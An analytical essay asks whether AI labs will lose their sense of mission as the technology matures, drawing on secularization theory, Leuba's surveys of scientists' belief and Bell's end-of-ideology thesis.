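# Predictions that technical communities will outgrow ideology, and what they mean for AI labs

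## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

In the middle of the twentieth century, many sociologists expected modern education, science and technology to make religious belief disappear. Some expected political ideology to disappear too, especially among experts and engineers. On this view, a young technology attracts visionaries, but as it matures its builders become ordinary professionals who write standards, measure risks and need no larger cause to motivate them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a test of that expectation. The companies that build it have customers, shareholders and enormous budgets, yet many of the people who run them still speak of a historic mission.

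Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that humanity is "entering a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic and its rival OpenAI are frontier AI labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares late-2024 essays by Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and finds that both use much the same rhetorical strategy to picture a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Similar talk predates both companies. In The Immanent Frame's *the future of the religious past* (2026), a cultural sociologist recalls conducting about 40 interviews during four months of fieldwork in Silicon Valley in 2001. The religious imagination he found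 there was based on the modern belief that digital technology can solve every problem, including existential ones.

Not all builders talk this way. In October 2026 Altman wrote that he was "very uncomfortable" about people ascribing "religious force" to AI models, as Berkowitz reported in *OpenAI's Altman* (2026), and Jon Barron, a Google DeepMind scientist, urged colleagues to stay with "solving real problems". The academics Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Their thesis is about the technology, not its builders' state of mind, so even if they are right, it would take a further argument to show that AI researchers will end up rather like electrical engineers.

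### Ideology, mission and safety culture

A *technical community* is a group of people who share a technology, training and institutions for building it. Reactor engineers and AI researchers are two examples.

The most difficult term is *ideology*. In *The End of Ideology* (1960), the American sociologist Daniel Bell meant what he called total ideology, a passionate, all-inclusive system of beliefs that aims to transform a whole way of life. He complained that such a system lets people take ready formulas from an "ideological vending machine" instead of judging issues on their merits. In *Reflections on the End of Ideology*, the sociologist Dennis Wrong traced the term's bad reputation to the experience of totalitarianism, especially Soviet communism, and noted that the word had lacked its ominous overtones barely fifteen years earlier.

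Edward Shils defined the strict sense of ideology most carefully, in his encyclopedia article *Ideology*. He compared broad patterns of belief on nine criteria, including how tightly they are organized around one or two values, how closed they are to new elements, how much agreement they require and how far they are meant to govern conduct. Ideologies rate high on all nine. An outlook, such as Protestantism, is looser and includes many differing views, while a program, such as electoral reform, has one limited objective.

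Few engineers live under a doctrine of the kind Shils describes, so a forecast that they will not do so would almost certainly be right. For AI labs, it is more useful to define an ideology neutrally, as a shared set of beliefs about how the world should be changed, held with moral commitment, whether or not they are true. Even Shils, who defined ideology more strictly, accepted that ideologies contain true propositions and have sometimes drawn attention to things that scholars had missed.

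Bell (1988), in *The End of Ideology Revisited—Part II*, wrote that the concept of ideology had "unravelled completely". He criticized the anthropologist Clifford Geertz for stretching it to cover any world view that gives people orientation and meaning, which Bell thought neglected the political side that lets an ideology mobilize people. The neutral sense partly answers this objection because it requires moral commitment and a wish to change the world. But the objection still holds in part, because a broader definition makes it easier to find ideology everywhere and to claim that predictions of its end have failed. A company's earnest mission statement, for instance, does not refute a forecast that total ideologies will decline.

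*Mission-driven belief* is the conviction that an organization's work serves a goal of great moral or historical importance. People can hold it without a worked-out view of society. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces at length a Washington Post report based on conversations with more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic. They described a "shared mission to safeguard humanity" and a set of beliefs that staff treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous": that AI surpassing humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious. The shared mission is mission-driven belief, but the set of beliefs is closer to an ideology because it includes a position on what governments ought to do.

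A *sober engineering discipline* is a field run by standards, routine and measured risk, whose members need no larger cause to do the work. A field can develop the routines without its members giving up the cause. Bell made a similar point about religion in a note to *The End of Ideology Revisited (Part I)* (1988), where he argued that the term "secularization" conflates the shrinking authority of churches with changes in what people believe, and that the first does not determine the second. An AI lab could likewise acquire auditors, pay grades and a compliance department while its staff still believe they are deciding the future of humanity.

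The term *safety culture* comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced it after the Chernobyl accident and defined it in the agency's report *Safety Culture* (1991). It is the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention their significance warrants, as an "overriding priority". In practice, this includes a written policy that puts safety above production targets and project schedules when they conflict.

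INSAG called for "personal dedication" and a questioning attitude, and it warned that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. A workforce would not gain a safety culture just by losing all sense of purpose. Safety culture depends on what staff are dedicated to, and whether they stay dedicated to it when a deadline approaches.

### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms the argument about AI labs runs as follows.

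1. Many scholars expected modernization to dissolve religious belief, both in society and in people's minds. This is secularization theory.
2. Belief did not dissolve in general. The sociologist Peter Berger, who predicted religion's retreat in the 1960s, withdrew the prediction in the 1990s.
3. Forecasts that technical communities will outgrow ideology rest on the same reasoning: knowledge, training and routine crowd out belief in larger causes.
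4. AI labs are technical communities.
5. So belief in AI labs will probably last, and their safety arrangements must work in organizations full of believers.

Step 1 is a fairly safe claim about intellectual history. In his 1977 lecture "The Return of the Sacred", Bell quoted Max Weber's description of people who had lost their sense of prophecy and of the sacred as science and technology progressed. Bell thought most sociologists of his day shared this view. The words "in general" matter in step 2, because a theory can fail as a universal law and still describe many countries.

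Step 3 extends the argument from religion to ideology, which requires a reason to treat the two alike. Bell supplied one in a letter printed in Bell and Tismaneanu (1997). He described a shift in the West from religion to politics as the means of mobilizing passion, and called the resulting ideologies "secular religions". If ideologies serve the purpose that religions did, a mistake about how religions end may well recur in predictions about ideologies.

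The comparison between labs and religions has limits. Parents pass a religion on to their children, and it makes many promises that no experiment will settle. A lab hires adults and makes predictions that can be checked within a few years. Belief in a lab could be more fragile than religious belief, because failed predictions are hard to hide. It could also be sturdier, because a lab has much more choice over its members than a parish does.

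The step from the earlier premises to step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. A failed forecast of decline shows only that decline is not automatic, and half of all technical communities could still lose their ideology within a generation. Concluding that belief will "probably" persist requires a record of what happened in actual communities and an explanation of why some kept their belief and others lost it. The practical half of step 5 requires less support. If belief may well last within AI labs, and if safeguards designed for believers would also work among people who are indifferent, then planning for believers is prudent even at moderate odds.

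### Three claims that people run together

Critics and defenders of AI labs often make three claims together. The descriptive claim is that belief persists in a technical community as its technology matures. The causal claim is that something about the technology, perhaps its power or how distant its final goal is, sustains the belief. The evaluative claim is that this persistence is bad for safety. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any of them can be false while another is true.

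Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, presents the journalist Karen Hao's view that every empire has an ideology at its center, which propels it and justifies its expansion even where the resulting harm contradicts the stated mission. In this view, the AI industry's ideology is AGI for the benefit of all humanity. The passage mixes the claims that an ideology exists, that it drives expansion, and that it helps justify harm. The causal claim is about empires, so if it is right, a differently organized body might build the same technology without the belief.

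Belief at AI labs could also have causes that are not specific to AI. According to former employees in the Post's account, Anthropic screened its early recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office roles. A hiring manager described it in a text message as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. A company that selects employees for belief will have believers, whatever it makes. Founders may also want belief because it is useful. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* repeats Altman's remark that the most successful founders set out to create "something closer to a religion" and find that a company is the easiest way to do it.

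The critics have different harms in mind. In October 2026 Altman complained about people surrendering their judgment to AI models, which he called "a real safety issue". The Canopy Forum essay warns that regulation built on quasi-religious premises lacks legitimacy among citizens who do not share them. Neither complaint directly addresses whether a lab with a strong sense of mission has more accidents than a lab without one. A former Anthropic employee came closer to that question, telling the Post that colleagues reasoned "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". But people who sincerely expect catastrophe might also be the readiest to halt a dangerous training run, so the evaluative claim has to be settled by looking at conduct.

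### Signs that a community has outgrown its ideology

Nobody can observe a conviction directly. INSAG faced this problem with safety culture, so it looked for tangible signs of intangible attitudes. It also foresaw that every organization would respond to its description of good practice with "But this is what we do already". An organization's description of itself is therefore weak evidence of its ideology, just as it is of its safety.

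One sign that a community has outgrown its ideology is that it describes its purpose in terms of products, users and tolerances, and no longer mentions the future of humanity. But wording can mislead. Shils thought that when the crisis behind an ideology passes, its distinctive beliefs may survive as a "ceremonially asserted formula", which members recite but no longer act on. So the better test is whether the purpose affects any decisions. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. If the company one day gives up a profitable release to keep that promise, that would show that the purpose still guides its decisions.

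People's reasons for joining and leaving are harder to fake. In a field that has outgrown ideology, they join for pay, interesting problems or a convenient city, and leave for similar reasons. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reported Amodei's concern that new hires were not there for the mission. That fits Shils's observation that new recruits are especially likely to turn to ideas from outside the original system. It also shows that the chief executive still cares whether employees believe in the mission. In the same months, however, an Anthropic researcher quit with the warning that the industry had not internalized the "civilizational stakes" of its work, as Chivers reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). A researcher who resigns over those stakes still believes in them but has lost faith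 in the employer.

Ideological groups and sober disciplines also differ in how they respond to contrary evidence. Shils thought ideology conflicts with truth mainly because its adherents are closed to new evidence and distrust anyone who does not share their disposition. When a test goes badly, members of a sober discipline change the standard or the schedule without questioning anyone's loyalty. The evidence from inside the labs is mostly testimony. In TaxProf Blog's *searching for god in silicon valley* (2026), a religious writer working among AI researchers reports that many of the colleagues the writer most admires are deeply uneasy about the possibility of being wrong, and act accordingly. This is some evidence, but it covers only colleagues whom one writer admires, and a record of plans actually changed would be stronger.

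### Ideology and confident forecasts

A person can be very confident that AI will have enormous consequences and still have no ideology. A forecast is a belief about what will happen, whereas an ideology includes beliefs about what ought to happen and a commitment to bringing it about. The two are easy to confuse because most ideologies contain forecasts.

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, each put the chance that AI will do most office work within ten years at 90 percent. Ana says she will drop to 50 if AI systems still cannot run a payroll department unsupervised in four years. Ben believes that ending office work will set humanity free, and that his company exists to do it. Four years later, the systems still cannot run payroll unsupervised. Ana drops to 50. Ben stays at 90, explains that the breakthrough will now be even more sudden, and begins to wonder whether Ana belongs on the team.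 Asking how sure they were at the start would not have distinguished Ana's forecast from Ben's creed, because both would have said 90 percent.

Ben could have lowered his estimate, as Ana did, and kept his hope for humanity. He would then have had both a sound forecast and an ideology in the neutral sense. Bell wanted something like this combination. He thought people still needed utopias, but that the ladder to them had to be empirical and no longer a "faith ladder". A utopia had to specify in advance the route, the sacrifices required and who would make them.

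Real cases are harder to classify than Ana's and Ben's. In a 2022 internal memo quoted by the Post, Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. That has the form of a forecast, and it may be a good one. If AI turns out to be as powerful as he expects, "historic" will have been a plain description of the work. But we can't tell from the number alone whether he and his staff hold it as Ana held hers or as Ben held his. We would need to know what evidence has changed it since, and what happened to the people who argued for a different figure.

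## How far secularization theory failed

The argument about AI labs relies on the failure of secularization theory, so it matters which parts of the theory failed. The theory did badly as a universal law, but some of its mechanisms have held up. A large international study published in 2025 gives a narrower version more support than the theory's critics expected in the 1990s.

### How modernization might weaken religion

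The best-known mechanism is Max Weber's disenchantment. In *The Disenchantment of Modern Life*, an extract from his lecture "Science as a Vocation", Weber distinguished it from the spread of knowledge. Most passengers on a streetcar have no idea what makes it move, and Weber thought that people in traditional societies knew far more about their own tools. But modern passengers believe they could find out whenever they wished. They believe that no mysterious forces are involved and that, in principle, people can "master all things by calculation". Someone who thinks this way has no need to use magic or plead with spirits.

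Weber expected people to keep believing in conflicting values even as they came to explain the world by calculation. He pictured the old gods climbing out of their graves as impersonal forces and resuming their struggle for power over people's lives. He agreed with Tolstoy that science cannot tell anyone how to live, and he mocked the "big children" in the natural sciences who still hoped that physics or astronomy would reveal the meaning of the world. A technician can work out the best means, but usually starts with the end already settled. Disenchantment in Weber's sense removes spirits from the explanation of how a machine works, but leaves open what the machine is for, and engineers can be as fervent about that as anyone else.

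Another mechanism is the separation of institutions, which sociologists call differentiation. States, markets, schools and hospitals come to run by their own rules, and people go to a doctor or a welfare office for help they once sought from a priest. In *The Decline of Religion*, the sociologist Steve Bruce (2013) argues that much of this was unintended. When industrial Britain needed better schools and welfare, the state first tried to fund them through the state churches. Devout Presbyterians, Baptists, Methodists and others objected, so the state gradually provided secular services instead.

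In *Toward a New Paradigm for the Sociology of Religion?*, the German sociologist Detlef Pollack explains Peter Berger's argument that a religious idea seems obviously true as long as nearly everyone nearby shares it. Berger called this social backing a plausibility structure. When followers of rival faiths or people with no faith move nearby, the idea becomes one option among several and no longer seems obvious. Believers can defend themselves by thinking less of their rivals. Pollack's example is the Presbyterians of nineteenth-century Scotland, who stereotyped a wave of Irish Catholic immigrants as undisciplined drunkards and so never had to ask whether the Catholics might be right.

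### Berger's forecast and what became of it

In 1968 Berger told the *New York Times* that by the twenty-first century religious believers would probably survive only in "small sects, huddled together to resist a worldwide secular culture". The American sociologist Rodney Stark quotes this forecast in *Secularization, R.I.P.* (1999), and also Berger's comparison of the believer to a Tibetan astrologer on a long visit to an American university. Stark noted that American campuses had since welcomed the Dalai Lama very warmly.

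Berger withdrew the forecast before its date arrived. In *Secularism in retreat*, Berger (1996) wrote that the world was, with some exceptions, "as furiously religious as it ever was". Modernization had weakened religion in some places and provoked powerful religious movements in others. An Islamic revival was strong in modern cities, and Latin America had between forty and fifty million Evangelical Protestants, most of them the first in their families. Berger was especially struck that churches that had trimmed their teaching to suit secular taste were shrinking almost everywhere, while movements full of miracles and strict rules grew. If the world had been turning secular, the churches that adapted should have survived best.

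In The Hedgehog Review's *Interview with Peter Berger* (2006), Berger said that he had changed his mind in stages because of the evidence, and that most sociologists of religion had given up the original secularization thesis by the late 1970s or early 1980s.

Berger later moved part of the way back toward secularization theory. In a 2015 essay for The American Interest, he wrote that the theory was "not completely mistaken". It fitted western Europe and an international intelligentsia, and the error had been to generalize from them to the whole world. He also granted that modern societies need a secular way of reasoning, above all in science and technology, since nobody can fly an airplane on the principles of Islamic law. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Secularization Theory and Social Peace*, he said he had overlooked that "an individual may be both religious and secular". For example,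 a surgeon can pray on the way to the operating room and follow the textbook during the operation.

Pollack thinks that Berger conceded more than he realized. Berger still held that modernity inevitably brings rival worldviews together and that their rivalry undermines certainty. If both are true, modernization weakens religious conviction, which is the core of the theory he said he had abandoned. Berger replied that pluralism changes how people believe but not what they believe. Pollack doubts this, because growing numbers of western Europeans describe God as a vague higher power rather than a person. Whether a belief that has become vaguer in this way has lasted or declined depends on who is judging, and the same difficulty will arise with any AI lab whose talk of saving humanity softens into talk of benefiting users.

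### The quarrel over the record

Stark had never accepted the theory and enjoyed listing its failures. In the eighteenth century, the English freethinker Thomas Woolston set a date for the end of Christianity. Frederick the Great expected it to end sooner, and Voltaire predicted it would end within fifty years. Thomas Jefferson expected every young man then living in the United States to die a Unitarian.

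Stark's argument about the starting point is much better than a list of bad guesses, which proves little about the underlying trend. Religion can only have declined in Europe if it was once strong there, and he argued that it never was. A medieval Dominican prior advised preachers to look for the laity at markets and tournaments, since they rarely came to church. The surviving parish churches could hold only a fraction of the people who lived near them, and many priests could not recite the Ten Commandments. Stark also cited Muslims in Java, where those who had been to college were more likely than the uneducated to keep the daily prayers and the fasts, the opposite of what the theory implies. He complained that secularization theorists allowed only for decline.

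Bruce defends his theory as an explanation of what happened in Western industrial democracies from about the end of the eighteenth century, when specific changes undermined religion. Much of the world has not yet gone through those changes, so he sees no reason to expect it to be secular. He says his critics are attacking a prediction he never made, that religion dies out with the passage of time. Even diversity, he argues, weakens faith only where people prize personal liberty and treat one another as equals. Elsewhere a society may respond to diversity with expulsions and forced conversions, as Europe did for two centuries.

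To his credit, Bruce named a result that would count against his theory, even though its many conditions might make it seem impossible to refute. Religion would have to become more popular in a country where the secularizing forces are still at work. Neither the Latin American nor the post-Soviet revivals clearly meet that description. The United States long looked like the most awkward case for him because it was rich, free, religiously diverse and devout, and Stark relied on it heavily. It is less awkward now because the share of Americans who identify with any religion fell by 13 percentage points between 2010 and 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world*. Bruce had told Berger in *The curious case of the unnecessary recantation* (2001) that he need not have recanted. Berger admired Bruce's stubbornness but remained unpersuaded.

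Stark and Bruce also disagree about what competition does to belief. Stark reversed Berger's mechanism, arguing that rival churches have to work for their members while a state church grows lazy. This fits the United States, but José Casanova (2006), in *Rethinking Secularization*, points out that it does not fit Europe, where near-monopoly churches in Poland and Ireland kept their members while religion often declined in freer religious markets elsewhere. To reconcile the two, Pollack suggests that competition sends people looking for the best religion in countries where almost everyone thinks some religion is true, but gives people another reason not to bother where most are secular. His hypothesis is sensible, and it would mean that exposure to rival views can strengthen belief in one setting and weaken it in another.

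Part of the disagreement comes from the word "secularization" itself. Casanova, a sociologist of religion, separates three claims that both sides tend to treat as one. Differentiation is the release of the state, the economy and science from religious control. Decline is the loss of religious belief and practice. Privatization is the withdrawal of religion from public life into people's homes and consciences. *Is Secularization Global?* (Casanova, 2013) describes differentiation as a worldwide development, and decline as common in western Europe but not global. The privatization claim has held up poorly even in Europe, where religious disputes have returned to the center of politics.

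Modernization and religious decline don't always occur together. The United States had a modern secular state from the start and a very religious population, while Confucian China looked irreligious by European standards long before it was modern. Something other than modernization must therefore explain much of why some societies are more religious than others. Casanova suggests that Europeans came to see the loss of religion as a normal part of becoming enlightened, so people who wanted to be modern had a reason to give it up. He may underrate material factors, but a similar belief could affect technical communities. Engineers who think that serious engineers have no causes might drop theirs, or at least stop mentioning them at work.

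### Decline from one generation to the next

The best evidence for a general pattern of decline comes from *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025). It tests the idea of a secular transition, in which countries start to secularize at different times but then go through a similar process. In this account, adults seldom abandon their faith, but they stop acting on it while still teaching it to their children. The children take it less seriously because they don't see their parents make sacrifices for it.

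The researchers expected people to drop the most demanding parts of religion first. Going to services takes time every week, treating religion as important takes some effort, and calling oneself a Christian or a Buddhist takes almost none. So participation should fall first, then importance, then belonging. They used Pew surveys from 111 countries between 2008 and 2023 to compare adults under 40 with older adults on each measure. They also ranked the countries from most to least religious and treated each country's rank as its stage in the transition.

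The age gaps appeared roughly where predicted. Pew Research Center gives Senegal as an early case. There, 78 percent of older adults attend services weekly, 14 points more than younger adults, but almost everyone of any age identifies as Muslim and calls religion very important. In Denmark, a late case, hardly anyone attends services, and the gap is in affiliation. Among older adults, 79 percent have a religious affiliation, 26 points more than among younger adults. The United States is in the middle, with age gaps in attendance, affiliation and the importance people give religion.

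To compare the timing, Stolz and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each measure. Without the control variables and the separate terms for the two age groups, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a(s-b)}}$$

where *R* is the share of people who are religious by that measure, *s* is how secular the country is overall, *a* sets how steeply the curve falls, and *b* is its midpoint, the level of secularity at which half the people are still religious by that measure. The predicted order requires the midpoint for participation to come first and the one for belonging last. It did. Among younger adults, the midpoint for importance lay about 0.38 units further along the secularity scale than the one for participation, and the midpoint for belonging lay another 0.96 units beyond that. People stop attending services and stop caring about religion at fairly similar stages, then keep the label for a long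 time. This differs a little from Bruce, who thinks that activity, belief and identity start at different heights and fall more or less together.

The same order appeared in a second set of surveys covering 58 countries. It also appeared, less neatly, in 17 countries surveyed at least five times over roughly four decades. The researchers estimated from those 17 that a full transition takes close to 250 years.

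That number is uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge, because it extrapolates from forty years of observation to more than two centuries and assumes that every country moves at the same average pace. The main analysis relies on a similar assumption, because it treats present-day countries as different stages of the same transition, with Senegal at an earlier stage than Denmark. South Africa, one of the 17, became more religious on all three measures. Very religious countries such as Nigeria and Ethiopia show little or no gap between young and old. The researchers take this to mean that the transition has not yet started there, but a country that was never going to secularize would show the same pattern. Muslim-majority countries have so far shown only the first two steps.

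Some countries do not fit the model at all. In Russia, Georgia, Serbia and other post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, generations differ little in how religious they are, and sometimes the young are more religious. The authors suggest that communist governments pushed religion below its natural level and a nationalist revival then raised it again, though they admit they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. Catholic and Protestant countries that had also lived under communism, such as Poland and the Czech Republic, fit the model fairly well. Israel is also an exception, because very religious Jews there have more children than secular ones, so a growing share of young Israelis come from devout homes.

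Jörg Stolz, the lead author, said in a University of Lausanne interview, *The great religious decline* (2025), that the mechanism works while people earn enough to live reasonably well and feel secure, but stops in a severe crisis. After the Soviet collapse, the Orthodox Church was one of the few institutions that still functioned, and Georgia had the most spectacular religious revival of all.

Even if every country were on this path, the world as a whole could become more religious for some time, because the poorest countries tend to be the most devout and to have the most children, so they make up a growing share of humanity. In 2020, 75.8 percent of the world's people identified with a religion, and the unaffiliated share had risen by nearly one percentage point in a decade, according to Pew figures reported by The Catholic Herald (2025). Individual countries changed much faster. In *How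 the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) counted ten countries and territories with an unaffiliated majority, up from seven, with Uruguay, the Netherlands and New Zealand joining the list. Berger wrote in 1996 that he saw no reason to expect a less religious twenty-first century, which so far has been nearly right for the world as a whole but wrong for many countries.

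### The exception for educated people

Berger's retraction allowed two exceptions to the world's continuing religiosity, which are a problem for people who apply it to AI labs. The first was western Europe, though he was somewhat unsure about it because many Europeans who avoid church still hold religious beliefs. The second, which he did not doubt, was an international subculture of people with Western-style higher education, "especially in the humanities and social sciences". He described this subculture as secular by any measure and remarkably similar across countries, and admitted that he did not quite know why this kind of education had such an effect.

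Technical communities recruit from much the same universities. Professors are therefore a better guide than Brazilian Pentecostals to whether religion will last among AI researchers, and the old theory was right about professors. One of Berger's explanations for the religious revival was that many people joined religious movements partly out of resentment toward a secular elite that controlled the schools, the courts and the media. That explanation fits a frontier AI lab badly, because most of its employees belong to that elite or are close to it.

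There are reasons to be cautious about this. Berger singled out the humanities and social sciences and did not mention engineers, and Stark cites surveys in which scientists' belief in a God who answers prayer had barely changed over most of a century. Education has not kept people secular everywhere, either. Berger noted that in Egypt and Turkey, the women who took up the veil were often the daughters of secular professionals. Stark reports a sharp rise in orthodox Islamic belief among university students in Ankara, the future scientists and engineers of a country that had been officially secular for decades.

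The larger difficulty is that people can give up religion without giving up ideology. Berger called this same educated subculture the principal "carrier" of progressive, Enlightenment beliefs and values, though he asserted this without measuring it. Those are beliefs about how the world should change, and many people hold them with moral commitment, so under the neutral definition they are an ideology or close to one. If Berger was right, this elite kept such convictions after leaving the church. His other explanation for the revival could apply to them too. He argued that modern life undermines old certainties, that many people find uncertainty hard to bear, and that any movement promising certainty, religious or not, will attract followers.

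The exception most weakens the claim that AI researchers will stay religious, which hardly anyone makes. It doesn't refute the claim about ideology, but it removes much of the support that the worldwide religious revival seemed to give it, because Pentecostal growth in Latin America is poor evidence about what people with doctorates in San Francisco will believe.

### What carries over to technical communities

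Modernization alone does not determine whether belief lasts. Even Stolz and colleagues, whose results are the strongest support for secularization theory in decades, find that the process continues only where life is secure and improving, and they have not yet separated its causes. Bruce's account requires diversity combined with respect for personal liberty. Pollack's hypothesis depends on what the surrounding majority already thinks. Anyone who predicts that AI labs will become less ideological as the technology matures, or that they will stay as they are, therefore needs to explain what conditions would produce that outcome.

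The speed of religious decline is almost no guide to how quickly a lab might lose its ideology. Where religion declines, it does so over many decades, as less religious children replace their parents, whereas a lab can replace most of its staff within years. A lab could therefore lose its ideology in a tenth of the time a country takes to lose its religion, or renew it with each group of new hires.

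The order in which religion declines may carry over better to AI labs. If people give up the most demanding parts of a belief first, staff at a lab that was losing its ideology would begin by refusing to accept a lower salary or delay a product for its sake. They might go on calling themselves mission-driven for years, much as many Danes who never go to church still belong to one.

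## The same forecast about scientists, engineers and experts

Eighty years before Berger made his exception for highly educated people, the psychologist James Leuba predicted that American scientists would lose their faith, and gathered figures that others could later check. In the 1950s several sociologists made a similar prediction about Western intellectuals' politics. AI researchers are more like scientists and intellectuals than like Senegalese or Danish worshippers, so these predictions are a better guide to what might happen in a lab.

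### Leuba's prediction about scientists

In 1914 Leuba asked 1,000 scientists listed in the directory *American Men of Science* whether they believed in a God who answers prayer and in personal immortality. In a 1916 book he predicted that disbelief would grow as education spread. He repeated the survey in 1933. The historian Edward Larson and the journalist Larry Witham put the same questions to another 1,000 scientists in 1996, and to members of the National Academy of Sciences in 1998. C. Mackenzie Brown's *The Conflict Between Religion and Science* (2003) compares the results.

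| Share who believe | 1914 | 1933 | 1996 or 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scientists, in a personal God | 41.8% | about 33% | 39.3% |
| All scientists, in immortality | 50.6% | – | 38.0% |
| Eminent scientists, in a personal God | 27.7% | 15% | 7.0% |

Among scientists in general, belief in God fell by only 2.5 percentage points in 82 years, which counts against Leuba's prediction. With roughly 750 replies to the first survey and 600 to the last, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The press treated this as the whole result, and the Los Angeles Times' *Science Hasn’t Reduced Religiosity, Study Says* reported that Leuba "was wrong".

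Belief in immortality fell by almost 13 points, too much to attribute to chance, and outright disbelief more than doubled. Leuba had also asked the nonbelievers whether they would have liked to live forever. According to Larson and Witham's account, published by Beliefnet (2016), 73 percent said yes in the first survey and about 36 percent in 1996. Among eminent scientists, belief in God fell by three quarters, as Leuba expected. Larson told UGA Research Magazine that a Christian newspaper and a humanist journal had each claimed his 1996 result for its own side.

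Brown found serious flaws in the comparison by applying Leuba's selection rules to the 1910 directory and noting each scientist's field. Chemists were the largest group, at about a fifth of the less eminent scientists, and engineers made up more than a tenth. Larson and Witham drew their 1996 sample from biology, mathematics, physics and astronomy, which left out chemists and engineers. Biologists made up half of their sample, compared with about 35 percent of Leuba's. The figures of 41.8 and 39.3 percent therefore describe different mixes of fields. Correcting for this might not support Leuba's forecast, because Larson and Witham think that engineers and physicians believe about as much as the American public does. If they are right, including those groups would probably have raised the 1996 figure.

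The 1998 sample of eminent scientists was more select than Leuba's. He picked about 400 people from the thousand or so whom leading scientists had marked as the most important in the directory, while the 1998 sample came from the National Academy. In every field Leuba surveyed, the more eminent people believed less, so the 1998 sample would have shown less belief even if nobody's views had changed since 1933. The starting figure of 27.7 percent also covers only the half of Leuba's eminent scientists who received a reworded questionnaire. The figure for all of them was 31.6 percent.

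Leuba's own two surveys are easier to compare because he conducted both the same way. Between 1914 and 1933, belief in God fell from 34 to 17 percent among eminent physical scientists and from 17 to 12 percent among eminent biologists. American Scientist's *Evolution, Religion and Free Will* gives an overall figure of 13 percent for 1933, compared with Larson and Witham's 15, and judges that Leuba's forecast was "clearly borne out". That seems right for eminent scientists, although the decline since 1933 was probably smaller than the raw figures suggest. Belief among less eminent scientists also fell between 1914 and 1933, so it must have risen again by 1996 unless the apparent rise came from the change of sample.

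The wording of Leuba's question is also a problem. NCSE, an American organization that defends the teaching of evolution, pointed out in a critique that anyone who believed in a God who does not answer prayers had to answer "no". A Harvard professor who chose non-belief in 1996 wrote to Larson and Witham that this was "an unduly harsh picture". The professor often tried to be open to the influence of what is good, and was happy to call that praying to God.

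A better-matched comparison gives Leuba moderate support. *Secularization and Religious Change among Elite Scientists* (Ecklund, Park and Veliz, 2008) compared professors in the same seven disciplines at elite American universities in 1969 and 2005. The share with no religious affiliation rose from 45 to 51 percent. Among natural scientists it rose from 40 to 55 percent, while among social scientists it barely moved. Fewer professors went to services at least monthly, but the share who went a few times a year doubled, to 30 percent. The share who had grown up without a religion also doubled, from 7 to 14 percent, so some of the growth in non-affiliation came from recruitment rather than from professors changing their minds.

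### What the surveys could not detect

Leuba attributed eminent scientists' loss of faith more to temperament than to scientific knowledge. He argued that people who make discoveries tend to resist authority and tradition, and that the same independence frees them from the social pressure to believe. The Harvard theologian W. W. Fenn suggested, less flatteringly, that absorption in a specialty leaves little interest in anything else. Neither man could test his idea, but both explanations give knowledge a smaller role than the simple version of the forecast does.

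Brown applies Leuba's idea to engineers. An engineering course may never ask students to examine their worldview, and Brown cites an observation that fundamentalist parents often hope their children will study engineering for that reason. If independence of mind is what erodes belief, technical training need not erode it. This weakens the prediction that technical people will be among the first to give up their beliefs. Leuba's strongest numbers came from the most eminent pure scientists, and hardly any engineers were among them.

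Leuba also expected religious commitment to survive in a different form. He wrote in 1921 that the decline of the two Christian doctrines would "usher in a new epoch in the religious history of mankind". He believed that many disbelieving scientists had replaced the traditional God with spiritual beliefs of greater ethical significance. In a book published after his death, he described the churches he hoped for, which would have music, ritual and confession but no appeals to supernatural beings. He named the Unitarians and the Ethical Culture societies as early examples. He also wrote of a cosmic "urge to perfection" that works through evolution and drives people to improve themselves and their surroundings.

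None of these surveys could have tested that part of the forecast. A chemist who stopped praying and came to believe that science would perfect the human race would have counted as a nonbeliever in 1914, 1933 and 1996. The surveys are therefore good evidence that belief in two Christian doctrines declined among eminent scientists, but almost no evidence about whether mission-driven belief did.

### The end of ideology

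Bell, Shils and the political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset made their prediction about politics. In *The End of Ideology*, Bell limited it to intellectuals in the West, among whom "the old passions are spent". He mainly meant the passion for socialism, and he thought that a radicalism preoccupied with taking industry into public ownership had lost its meaning. Workers were more satisfied with society than intellectuals were, partly because they had expected less of it.

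Wrong attributed the thesis to the success of the welfare state as well as to disillusionment with Soviet communism. Unions were strong, all parties had accepted full-employment policies, and Lipset wrote that "the fundamental political problems of the industrial revolution have been solved". Shils hoped that a "politics of civility" would replace ideological politics.

If the great questions were settled, the remaining ones would be technical, and trained experts could answer them. President John F. Kennedy made this argument at Yale in 1962, when he told the graduates that the country's economic decisions were now a matter of practical management rather than warfare between rival ideologies.

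Bell was more doubtful about what expertise could do for people. He noticed that some young intellectuals had turned to science as an outlet, which often narrowed their talent into "mere technique". He also thought that the emotional needs ideology had served remained and that nobody knew how to mobilize them, so he was not predicting that technical people would have no causes.

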